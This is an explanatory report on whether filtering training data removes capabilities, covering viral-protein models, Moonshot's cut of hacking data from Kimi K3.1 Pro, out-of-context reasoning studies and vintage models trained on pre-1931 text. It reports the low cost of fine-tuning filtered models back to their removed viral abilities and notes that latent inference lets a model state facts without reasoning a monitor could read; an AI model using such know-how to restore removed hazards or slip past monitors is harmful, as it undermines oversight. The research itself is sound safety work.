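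The unfiltered models predicted retroviral proteins better than those of any other family, so their predictions for that family had the most room to get worse. More generally, filtering tended to do the most damage to predictions for families that the unfiltered model had predicted well. For two other families, with 14 sets of measurements between them, the mutation score hardly changed after filtering. The filter may have failed because related proteins taught the model everything that the removed ones would have. Or the unfiltered model may have learned little from the removed proteins, which would have left the filter little knowledge to remove.

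A developer should check the unfiltered model's score before interpreting a small gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. ESM-2 models are worse at viral proteins than other protein models, so filtering could have a larger effect on a better design. The effect could also be smaller if the better design learns more from related proteins.

At 650 million parameters, the narrower filters, which removed only some families, mostly harmed predictions for those families and left the others nearly unchanged. This is some evidence that the models learned viral proteins largely family by family. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to withhold one family and keep the rest, since data on the rest would do little to replace it.

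### The cost of restoring what the filter removed

Transfer matters less if a user can train the model on the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences and measured the computation needed to match the unfiltered model's average score. For the largest model, the most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. Fine-tuning made the models very slightly worse at non-viral proteins.

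The number of tokens needed rose with model size, from almost none for the two smallest models. The researchers had expected larger models to need fewer tokens because they learn faster. They did learn faster, but filtering had left them so much further behind that they still needed more. Rathi and Radford found the opposite in their language models: larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training.

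Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the cost grew roughly in proportion to size. If that trend continued, restoring a model with 300 billion parameters would cost between $5,000 and $8,000. That is a long extrapolation from two points, but it suggests computing costs alone would not stop a determined organisation. The estimates exclude the work of finding the data, though protein data is mostly public.

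### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Removing hacking material from the training of a much larger model had a smaller effect. In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks and a version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent.

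Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. The company took a finished model with nearly 3 trillion parameters and trained it a great deal more, so this was not a new pretraining run on filtered text. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives a fuller account of the blog's section on cybersecurity. Moonshot noticed that hacking ability rose steadily as it increased this later training, and traced the rise to two sources:

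- security-related content in the data for mid-training, a stage of further training that developers usually place between pretraining and the final stages
- security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success

Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept general coding tasks. The comparison model was a checkpoint, or saved version, trained with that data left in.

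The same calculation as for the protein models gives a very different result:

(81 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 47.7 / 57.2 = 83%

The released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. This fraction slightly overstates how much it kept, because the comparison model was already close to the maximum score. The cuts doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5 to 19 percent. On a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent, the released model kept 73 percent of the improvement.

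The cuts may still have achieved what the company wanted. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so removing the data moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from above an existing open model to below it on that test. The removal did not make the model weak at hacking, and a developer who wanted that would have had to do much more.

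### Do facts stay out better than skills?

Filtering may work better on particular facts than on skills, which would explain the difference between 36 and 83 percent. A viral protein's sequence is the product of one evolutionary history, so a model can't derive it from general principles. Exploiting a software flaw takes some special knowledge, but it also takes reading code, forming a guess, testing it and trying again, all of which a model practises on ordinary programming tasks.

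*Deep Ignorance* offered a similar explanation for its own results. If that explanation is right, a developer could estimate before training how well a filter will work by asking how much of the subject consists of facts that someone had to discover by observation.

The two studies can't establish this, because they differ in too many other ways. Most importantly, the protein models never saw the excluded sequences, whereas Kimi K3 had already finished pretraining when Moonshot made the cuts and could solve a third of the tasks. Whatever it had learned about security by then was still in its parameters, and more coding practice could have made that knowledge easier to use. In that case, the 83 percent would come partly from security text in the pretraining data and not only from transfer.

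Incomplete filtering could also explain much of the difference. Protein databases record which organism a sequence comes from, so the researchers could remove viral proteins almost perfectly. Security is much harder to separate from programming. An ordinary software project contains thousands of bug fixes, many of which show where the bug was and why it mattered. A filter that removes articles about hacking would probably miss most of these.

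The tests also differed. The protein models had to predict letters or rank mutations without a chance to reason first. Moonshot gave its model the program's source code, a short hint and three attempts. Some of the model's success may therefore come from reasoning and trial and error during the test, rather than from what it learned about security in training.

Earlier experiments help to separate the kind of subject from the thoroughness of the removal.

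| | Thorough removal | Partial removal |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly particular facts | Viral proteins: 36% of the gain from scale remained | gpt-oss: halving several biology datasets had no substantial effect |
| Mostly general skills | LittleLearner: solved fewer than half as many Grade 8 mathematics problems as the unfiltered model | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 83% of the gain over its predecessor remained |

These four cases come from different models and tests, so the table supports only a rough comparison. Even so, how thoroughly the material was removed accounts for all four results, while whether it taught facts or skills accounts for only two. The second explanation doesn't fit OpenAI's partial removal, which did little even though biology is full of facts, or LittleLearner, which lost a skill once its developers had removed enough material.

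How much a developer must remove does seem to depend on the subject, though. To take away Grade 8 mathematics, Li and colleagues removed everything above Grade 5 in every subject, whereas the protein researchers took away much of their models' viral ability by removing less than 1 percent of the sequences. In principle, a developer may be able to remove a skill as fully as a set of facts, but doing so means removing the many ordinary materials from which a model can assemble the skill. A company that sells a programming assistant can't remove ordinary code, because its product depends on it.

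The protein study also allows a comparison between two kinds of laboratory measurement, with the same filter, training and models. Some measure stability, which is whether a mutated protein keeps its folded shape, and others measure fitness, which is how well the protein does its job. In the two largest models, filtering lowered the average score on viral proteins more for fitness than for stability. Stability probably depends more on rules that all proteins share, so a model could learn more about it from non-viral proteins. This evidence for the explanation is modest because it comes from only a few dozen sets of measurements, but it avoids the problems of comparing proteins with software.

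A better test would remove equal amounts of a fact-heavy subject and a skill-heavy one from the same training text. The training data that Roland and colleagues assembled suits this test well. They set aside about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a relatively rare programming language. The 16 billion tokens they retained included research papers in the same format as the excluded ones, so a filtered model would not do worse just because the layout was unfamiliar.

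Roland and colleagues tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on excluded subjects but stayed small on retained ones. This agrees with the protein results. But their summary score averages the compute ratios of all the excluded subjects, which could hide a difference between facts and skills. If skills transfer more easily, Lisp should have a higher compute ratio than virology, because the retained text contains many programs in other languages.

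## Testing whether a model infers a missing fact from scattered hints

In out-of-context reasoning, a model draws a conclusion from evidence scattered across its training text, like the harbour logs and almanacs in the tides example. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) seems to be the first direct study of whether a language model can piece together a censored fact from the hints left in its training data.

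Evans (2026) notes in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* that the reasoning may happen while the model computes its answer, or may already have happened during training.

All the experiments in *Connecting the Dots* have the same structure, with a hidden fact called z:

1. The researchers generate training documents d₁, d₂, …, dₙ. The documents depend on z but don't state it.
2. They fine-tune a finished model on these documents.
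3. They ask questions of a different form, which the model can answer reliably only if it has learned z. The model has to answer at once, without writing out any steps, and usually has none of the training documents in its prompt.

### Five unnamed cities

In the city task, z is the identity of a city that the documents refer to only by a number, such as "City 50337". Five numbers stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers wrote 5,045 short statements about each city. Roughly half gave the distance to a known city, such as 16,900 kilometres to Sydney, and the rest gave a compass direction.

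The distance from Sydney to City 50337 places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. The distance from Santiago gives a second circle, which crosses the first at two points, and a third distance usually shows which point is right. The researchers made the distances less precise by adding a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each one and rounding the result. They also used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, because a statement that City 50337 is 20 kilometres from Versailles would have revealed the answer by itself.

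The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, using different numbers and wording for each. When asked which city a number stood for, without being given any options, the models named the right city 56 percent of the time on average. Picking one of the five cities at random would be right 20 percent of the time.

The models could also use what they had inferred. One set of questions asked for a common food in the unnamed city, with one correct dish and four from nearby countries. No training statement mentioned food, so a model had to connect the city's number to a country and the country to its food. The models gave the correct dish an average probability of 57 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

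### A hundred coin flips

In the coin task, each document reports a single flip of a named coin, and z is how often that coin lands heads. Suppose the true figure is 70 percent. A head is then only 1.4 times as likely from this coin as from a fair one (0.7 / 0.5), so one document says almost nothing about the coin. With 100 flips of a fair coin, the standard error of the share of heads is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

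A share of 70 percent is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.05 = 4 standard errors above the 50 percent expected from a fair coin. A fair coin lands heads 70 or more times in about one of every 25,000 sets of 100 flips. Together, the hundred documents are very strong evidence that the coin is biased, but someone who inspected them one by one would find nothing to remove.

A model needs more documents to infer finer distinctions. Even an ideal observer needs at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time with 90 percent accuracy, and it needs 200 flips for 95 percent accuracy.

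The models trained on 1,500 flips of each coin, more than enough for a person to calculate whether it was biased. GPT-3.5 could usually tell which side a biased coin favoured, but it failed when asked whether a coin was biased or fair. GPT-4 did well on both kinds of question.

Neither model was good at putting a number on the bias. When asked whether a coin landed heads 70 or 80 times in 100, every copy leaned towards 80, but those trained on the 80 percent coin leaned further. The researchers could use the strength of this preference to tell which coin a copy had trained on for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all 8 copies of GPT-4. So the information was in the parameters, although a user who asked for it would often have got the wrong answer. One possible reason is that the models learned exaggerated biases. For a coin that landed on one side 80 percent of the time, they predicted that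 side more than 90 percent of the time.

### Functions, mixtures and parities

The other three tasks use arithmetic. In the function task, each document gives one input and one output of a function with a meaningless name, and the model has to write down the rule. In the mixture task, each document gives three input-output pairs from one of two unnamed functions, with no sign that there are two, and the model has to pick both from a list of five.

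In the parity task, eight named variables are each 0 or 1. A document gives only whether the sum of four to six of them is odd or even, so a reader has to combine several documents to work out the values. In a smaller example, if A + B is odd, B + C is odd and A + B + C is even, then A and C must be 1 and B must be 0.

| Task | Result for GPT-3.5 | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | Named the city 56% of the time | 20% |
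| Coins | Preferences revealed the right coin for 22 of 24 models | 12 of 24 |
| Functions | Defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time, and *x* + 5 almost never | about 5% |
| Mixture of functions | Picked the right pair more often than the baseline, but still poorly | 10% |
| Parities | Gave the right value a probability of 80% | 50% |

In the parity documents, the same variable can occur twice in one sum, and then it cancels out. Under the sampling rule that Treutlein and colleagues describe, about one document in seventeen reduces to a single variable, so a reader who notices this can learn that variable's value from the document alone. That may have made the task easier.

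The mixture task is probably the most relevant of the five to filtering, because real hints are rarely labeled as being about the same thing. It also produced some of the weakest results.

### Was the model just remembering the documents?

A model could pass these tests without having inferred anything during training. It might memorise the statements about City 50337, then recall some of them and work out the answer only when asked.

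To check whether the inference happens during training, Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning, up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt. On the cities, coins and parities tasks, it did essentially no better than its baseline. On the two function tasks, it beat the baseline but did worse than the fine-tuned models. A model that can't use the statements in its prompt is unlikely to succeed by recalling them from memory, so the fine-tuned models probably made the inference during training.

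The comparison isn't quite even, because the fine-tuned models had seen thousands of documents. But going from 10 documents in the prompt to 200 hardly helped, which suggests that the number of documents was not the main problem. The researchers also didn't allow written reasoning in this test. With it, a model might well have worked out where the city was.

It matters to developers whether a model infers a missing fact during training or only while writing its answer. A monitor can read reasoning written in the answer and intervene, but a model that has already inferred the fact during training can state it without writing out any steps.

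### What the larger model did better, and where inference failed

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. They skipped the functions task because of the cost. On the cities task, GPT-4's advantage may be partly because it learned the training task better, with a typical error of about 180 kilometres compared with 280 for GPT-3.5. On the other three tasks, the two models predicted new training examples about equally well, but GPT-4 still answered questions about the hidden fact better. This suggests that a stronger model infers more from the same hints.

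However, this comparison covers only two models, whose designs and fine-tuning methods may differ. When the researchers repeated the parity task with two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, both beat the baseline, but the 8-billion-parameter model was better than the 70-billion-parameter model at stating the values directly.

Some failures look arbitrary. GPT-3.5 could define *x* − 1 and, in another run, *x* + 883. But for *x* + 5 it tended to answer *x* + 2 or *x* + 3, as if it had learned that the function adds something small but not how much.

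When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 wrongly settled on Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish Paris from London but not from a small French town, so the researchers chose five famous cities. The model seems to have used the distances mainly to choose among places it was already likely to name.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), from the MATS research fellowship, offers an explanation that fits this. It found that fine-tuning on such tasks can amount to adding one steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity towards some concept whatever the input. This improves performance on the training task and in many other areas connected with the concept. A steering vector would also explain some odder results, such as an experiment cited in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning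 on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), in which models trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act as if they lived in that century.

If that is what happens, these experiments mostly show that models can use indirect evidence to identify something already covered in their training data. GPT-3.5's training data mentioned Paris many times, so the model only had to learn that a new label referred to it. A model whose training data never mentioned tides would have to form the concept itself, which is probably much harder.

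### Naming a chatbot from its behaviour

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a related ability in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. Abduction means inferring the best explanation of an observation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it has rained. In their first experiment, the possible explanations are in the training data and the observation is in the prompt.

Researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them. They then showed a model a conversation in which its own earlier replies had one of the habits, and asked the model for its name.

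After at least one German reply, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time. It already favoured that name before seeing any replies, using it 49 percent of the time, so the German accounts for only part of the result. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed on all three. The evidence is thin, with one success in six combinations of model and chatbot. Imran and colleagues also note that the model may not have reasoned at all, because training could have tied the name to anything German.

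Their second experiment may matter more for filtering. They trained GPT-4o over seven rounds to start more and more of its words with vowels. A copy that had first been trained on the descriptions of Axolotl got as far in four rounds as an ordinary copy did in seven. Retained text that only describes an excluded skill might likewise let a model recover that skill with less training, although the experiment tested one behaviour in one model.

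### Combining two facts

The simplest inference from scattered documents joins two facts. If one document names Russ's wife and another gives her birthplace, a model that has learned both should be able to say where Russ's wife was born. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested this on four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, using invented couples. For 450 couples, the training data included the combined question and its answer, to teach the models to join the two facts. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts.

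The models learned the separate facts almost perfectly, and they could answer most of the combined questions when allowed to write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy on the 243 couples was no better than chance.

The order in which a model stores facts does not fully explain these failures. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and it has to look up the wife before it can look up her birthplace. If training stored the birthplace in an earlier layer than the wife's name, the model would find the name too late to use it. But this should cause failure in only about half of the cases, and the models still failed when the researchers forced the facts into the right order.

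The models did have some success when both facts appeared in the same training document. They also had some success when only the first fact was invented and the model had known the second since pretraining. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name the language's creator. It got about 20 percent of such questions right. It knew the second fact only about 65 percent of the time, so it made the connection in roughly three of every ten cases where it could have.

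The same-document result is encouraging for filters that work on whole documents. Models seem to learn the connection between two revealing facts most easily when both appear in one text, and a filter can catch that text more easily than two texts with one fact each.

These experiments all added facts to models that were already trained, and models might handle facts learned in pretraining differently. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a closest friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered 97 percent of questions about single facts, but only about 1 percent of questions like "When was Y's closest friend born?"

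Karmim and colleagues then added texts that combined facts about some of the people. Accuracy on new questions that combined facts about those people rose as high as 76 percent, but it stayed at about 1 percent for everyone else, whatever the format of the added texts. They conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if its pretraining included combined facts about that person.

That is too strong as a general rule. Llama 3 8B had never seen the facts about the fictional Scala enthusiast combined in one text, and it still named Scala's creator some of the time. The largest model that Karmim and colleagues trained had 774 million parameters, about a tenth as many as Llama. The amount of training data also matters. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models can learn to chain facts without writing out the steps if they get a lot of it.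 According to Karmim and colleagues, the amount needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion for ordinary pretraining text. Its test puts the facts in the prompt, so a model only has to take two reasoning steps at once, without recalling anything from training. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, barely did better than guessing, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of that advantage.

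The leading models of 2026 do much better than this. In one informal test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of two-fact questions and 34 percent of three-fact questions immediately, with only meaningless filler before its answer. GPT-4 got about 10 and 4 percent right. GPT-6 Astra was right all 20 times on a question that goes from a capital city to its airport, to the inventor the airport is named after, to the length of the inventor's surname, and finally to a chemical element. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30 percent of the time.

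Such questions use well-known facts, and a model may have seen some of them together in training. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose first and last terms could have appeared in the same training text. But it would be unwise to assume that a model of this strength can't combine two retained facts just because small models can't. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the five tasks from *Connecting the Dots* on the newest models, so it is less clear how much models have improved at inferring a fact from hundreds of weak hints.

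### How a filtered training text differs

The hints in *Connecting the Dots* were extremely dense. Every document related to one of the hidden facts, and all of them came in a short final stage of training. At perhaps 40 tokens each, the 25,225 statements about cities total about a million tokens. They would make up 0.0002 percent of a pretraining dataset of 500 billion tokens if they were spread through it.

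The hints were also very clean. The same number always referred to the same city, and every statement came with an instruction explaining that such numbers stood for real cities, which specified the kind of answer to look for. In real training text, one writer may call a place "the harbour" while another gives its name in a different language, and nothing indicates that there is a missing fact to infer.

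Finally, the hidden facts were simple, each a famous city, a single number, or a short formula. Even a harmless subject like tides involves the pull of the moon and sun, the shape of the coast, and the relations between them. A model that inferred one of these would still not know the whole subject. *UnUnlearning* makes a similar point with the example of a tiger, whose parts don't reveal that such an animal exists.

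Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer anything dangerous in this way. They noted that ordinary training text might make inference harder because so much of it is irrelevant, but that its variety might also help. Their experiments can't show which effect is larger. They also didn't test how few hints a model needs.

### An experiment that would come closer

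A better test would hide a harmless fact in ordinary pretraining text and vary the number of hints. The fact should be invented, so that no other document reveals it, and random, so that the model can't guess it from general knowledge.

For example, the researchers could invent a ferry that often runs late when the wind blows from one direction, which they pick at random from eight. The ferry is late on 70 percent of crossings with that wind and 30 percent with any other. The hints are letters and diary entries that each mention one crossing, the wind that day and whether the boat was late. No document states the pattern, which can't be inferred from a single crossing.

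We can calculate how well an ideal reader would do. This reader is a clerk who collects the letters, counts the late crossings for each wind, and picks the wind with the most, guessing if there is a tie.

| Letters about the ferry | Late crossings expected with the right wind | With each other wind | Clerk picks the right wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 12.5% |
| 8 | 0.7 of 1 | 0.3 of 1 | 28% |
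| 40 | 3.5 of 5 | 1.5 of 5 | 66% |
| 200 | 17.5 of 25 | 7.5 of 25 | 99% |

The gap between the clerk's performance and the model's shows how much of the available evidence the model fails to use. If a small model needs 5,000 letters to match what the clerk infers from 200, and a larger model needs 1,000, a developer has some basis for estimating what an even larger model could do.

One pretraining run could test every number of hints. The researchers would invent 600 ferries and write 0, 8, 40, 200, 1,000 or 5,000 letters about each, with 100 ferries at each level. At 100 tokens each, the roughly 625,000 letters would make up one token in 8,000 of a 500-billion-token training text. With 100 ferries per level, the standard error of each score would be at most 5 percentage points. The researchers would then repeat the run at several model sizes with the same text.

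A few additions would make the results easier to interpret:

- For another 100 ferries, some documents state the pattern outright. If the model can't answer questions about these, its failures on the others mean little.
- Half of the ferries always have the same name, and writers refer to the rest in different ways. This measures how much the model depends on a consistent label.
- The researchers ask each question twice, once for an immediate answer and once with room to reason.
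- A further set of hidden facts links an invented name to something famous, as in the city task. If the model infers these but not the winds, it is recognising old concepts rather than finding new patterns.

If the ability appears only in large models, as two-step reasoning did in *Physics of Language Models*, testing only a cheap series of small ones would miss it and give false reassurance. Mixing the letters into further pretraining of a large open model would cost less than training one from scratch, but all the hints would then come late in training.

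As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment like this. The closest is probably in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025), where Wang, Tan and colleagues pretrained models of many sizes from scratch on artificial networks of facts and tested whether the models could fill in missing links. They estimate that a model of the best size can reason reliably over at most about 0.008 bits of information per parameter, or about one megabyte for a model with a billion parameters. But their training data consisted entirely of these artificial facts, and each missing link followed from a chain of others rather than from many weak hints.

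Vintage models, which developers train only on text from before a chosen date, offer a more natural test because that text contains real hints of discoveries nobody had yet made.

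## Testing whether a model reasons its way to ideas it never read

A vintage model is trained only on text written before a cutoff date. The cutoff excludes every later idea, so nobody has to decide where a subject ends, and researchers can check the model's answers against what people later discovered.

If a vintage model comes up with a later idea, its builders can also search its training text for a page that revealed the idea. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) objects to claims that language models make new discoveries, partly because outsiders can't search commercial models' training data to see whether a finding was already there.

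### A model from 1930 learns to program

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. In April 2026 it was the largest vintage model its makers knew of. They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

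On average, the twin did better than talkie on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were about equally good at basic language understanding and arithmetic. Bad transcription probably explains part of the remaining gap. When the team trained models on old texts that conventional software had transcribed from scans, the models reached only 30 percent of the performance that the same amount of computation achieved with human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. A failure by talkie may therefore be due more to transcription errors in its training data than to limits on what a model can infer.

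To test whether a model could learn a skill from outside its period, the team gave pairs of vintage and modern models of several sizes problems in Python, a programming language created decades after 1930. Each prompt included a few Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with size. All of the vintage models' correct answers were one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small edits of an example in the prompt.

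The best of these answers reversed a simple cipher. The prompt contained a function that moves every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the function that moves them back by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood inverse functions. It may have, but 100 attempts also leave a lot of room for luck. If a model gets a problem right with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

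1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that is right 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. That is useful to someone who can run all the programs and keep the one that works, but almost useless to someone who can't tell which one works.

The team hoped to release a larger successor, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, in summer 2026, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. They estimate they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Historical English text alone may not be enough to train a vintage model that reasons as well as the best models of 2026.

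### How later text gets in

When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed three of his laws. It also gave some correct details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. The team had used a classifier to catch anachronisms in the documents, but it missed some. Old books may have a modern introduction or footnotes, and some documents have the wrong date in the catalogue.

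Later training can bring in modern ideas too. The team used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version answered in the list format of modern web articles. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care over this stage. They taught their model, TypewriterLM, to converse using answers made only from words in a passage written before 1914, plus common function words such as "the". A program discarded any answer that contained another word.

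Luo and colleagues measured leakage in two ways, using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The first measure is surprise, the model's average penalty when it predicts a description of an event:

surprise = total penalty / (ln 2 × length of the description in bytes)

Dividing a model's surprise at a text by the text's length in bytes lets researchers compare models that split text into different tokens. Each vintage model's surprise began to rise around its cutoff date and stayed higher afterwards, while a modern model's stayed nearly flat.

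The second measure is recall, tested by asking each model about 1,744 of the events. Under the strict criterion, a model had to give the right year and correct information that was not in the question. The conversational version of talkie met this criterion for 34.5 percent of the events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 events after it. Under a looser criterion that ignores the year, 0.9 percent of the later events, or about nine, counted as leaks.

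Talkie shows no leakage by the strict measure, but its output still included information about Roosevelt. It gave the wrong year for two of the three laws, which shows how a leak can escape detection. Partial knowledge like this fails a strict recall test but could easily be enough to spoil an experiment on inference. A low leakage score also means little for a model that can't recall its legitimate training data. Before its conversational training, TypewriterLM met the strict criterion for only 0.9 percent of the events before its own cutoff.

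Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to later volumes of old journals. These volumes had passed the filter because the library catalogue sometimes dates a journal by the year it began.

Books without publication dates are harder still. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on classical Chinese texts with an intended cutoff of 1840. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, which put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting collection mostly stopped at 1644 but contained scattered twentieth-century material.

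Liu then had a language model date the books again and deleted paragraphs that contained later names or phrases. Searching the new collection for those same names and phrases showed only that the deletion had worked. A search for other signs of late writing found at least four whole books that appear to be from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924. Anyone who filters a hazardous subject can likewise keep some search terms out of the filter and use them only to check the result.

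To test the model itself, Liu used a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927, and divided the model's surprise by that of a modern model on the same passages. This quotient was 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for events after 1840:

1.326 / 0.958 ≈ 1.38

The ratio was about 1.00 when modern models were compared with each other. A ratio above 1 isn't reliable evidence of a cutoff, because the model from the failed first attempt had a ratio of about 1.09 even though its training text named later emperors thousands of times. Liu concludes that the ratio reflects how well the training text covers a period, and that none of the tests on the model reveals the leaks found by searching the text.

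Tests of a model's surprise or recall therefore can't rule out that one stray page in its training text contained the answer. If a vintage model makes an impressive discovery, its builders have to search the training text for that discovery.

### What GPT-1900 said about light and gravity

Michael Hla built GPT-1900 to see whether a model could arrive at the physics of the early twentieth century. He trained the 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens of text meant to predate 1900, then on more physics texts. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that was then trained with reinforcement learning to reason about why nineteenth-century physics can't explain certain observations, including the glow of hot objects, radioactive decay, and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

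*Machina Mirabilis*, Hla's account of the project, reports that the model concluded from descriptions of experiments that light consists of definite quantities of energy. The model also suggested that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in a small region. Both statements resemble ideas that Einstein published in 1905 and 1907. Hla still considers the model too small to reason meaningfully, and scores on school science questions in Luo and colleagues' paper support that view. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent.

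| Model | Parameters | Training text ends | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

A model that does no better than guessing on the harder questions probably did not reason its way to quantum theory. It could have produced those sentences in several other ways. The idea that light comes in pieces was not new, since Newton thought light was made of particles and many books from before 1900 discuss his theory. Einstein's more specific contribution in 1905 was that the energy of each piece is proportional to the light's frequency, so a stricter test would ask the model for that relationship. Similarly, a question that describes someone in free fall or inside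 an accelerating box already gives the model most of Einstein's thought experiment about gravity.

Text written after 1900 may also have helped. Hla discloses in another model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data". Hla has since trained separate models without that data, but the version that practised on contradictions seems to descend from the standard base model. Luo and colleagues add that GPT-1900 learned to converse from answers that modern language models wrote. The reinforcement learning could also have supplied hints, because a reward for good physical reasoning can carry information about the answer if its designer already knows the answer.

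Hla also made *GPT-1905*, which has the same design but was trained on text up to 1905. That text includes Max Planck's early work on the glow of hot objects, but not Einstein's explanation of light. If GPT-1905 reached the idea much more often than the earlier model, that would suggest that the extra hints matter. But GPT-1905 also had nearly twice as much training text, which could explain part of any difference.

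### Hassabis's test and Zahavy's argument

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder version of this test. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count success as artificial general intelligence. It would also be strong evidence that a model can work out an idea that was excluded from its training text.

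Tom Zahavy, a researcher at the same company, argues that current language models would fail. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, divides discovery into steps that Einstein once sketched in a letter. A scientist starts from experience, jumps to a set of basic assumptions, and then deduces consequences that observations can confirm or refute. The argument is that nothing a language model does well can supply the jump:

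- Finding patterns in data would not have been enough, because the data gave almost no reason to replace Newton's theory. Measurements agreed with it extremely well. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet.
- Deduction could not have done it either, because deduction needs assumptions to start from.
- Einstein found the missing assumption by imagining what a falling person would feel. A language model has only text, so Zahavy thinks it would need a simulated physical world in which to try things out.

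Zahavy concedes that a modern model could plausibly do the deductive part, deriving general relativity from the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915. It might even avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years, when they rejected nearly correct equations because they wrongly thought the equations contradicted Newton's law in simple cases.

This concession matters for Hassabis's test. Einstein had published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in 1907, so a complete training text from 1911 would contain the assumption that Zahavy considers out of reach. The test would then mostly measure the long deduction that followed. A cutoff of 1906 would test the jump itself. (A model trained only on English might have missed the idea in any case, because Einstein wrote in German.)

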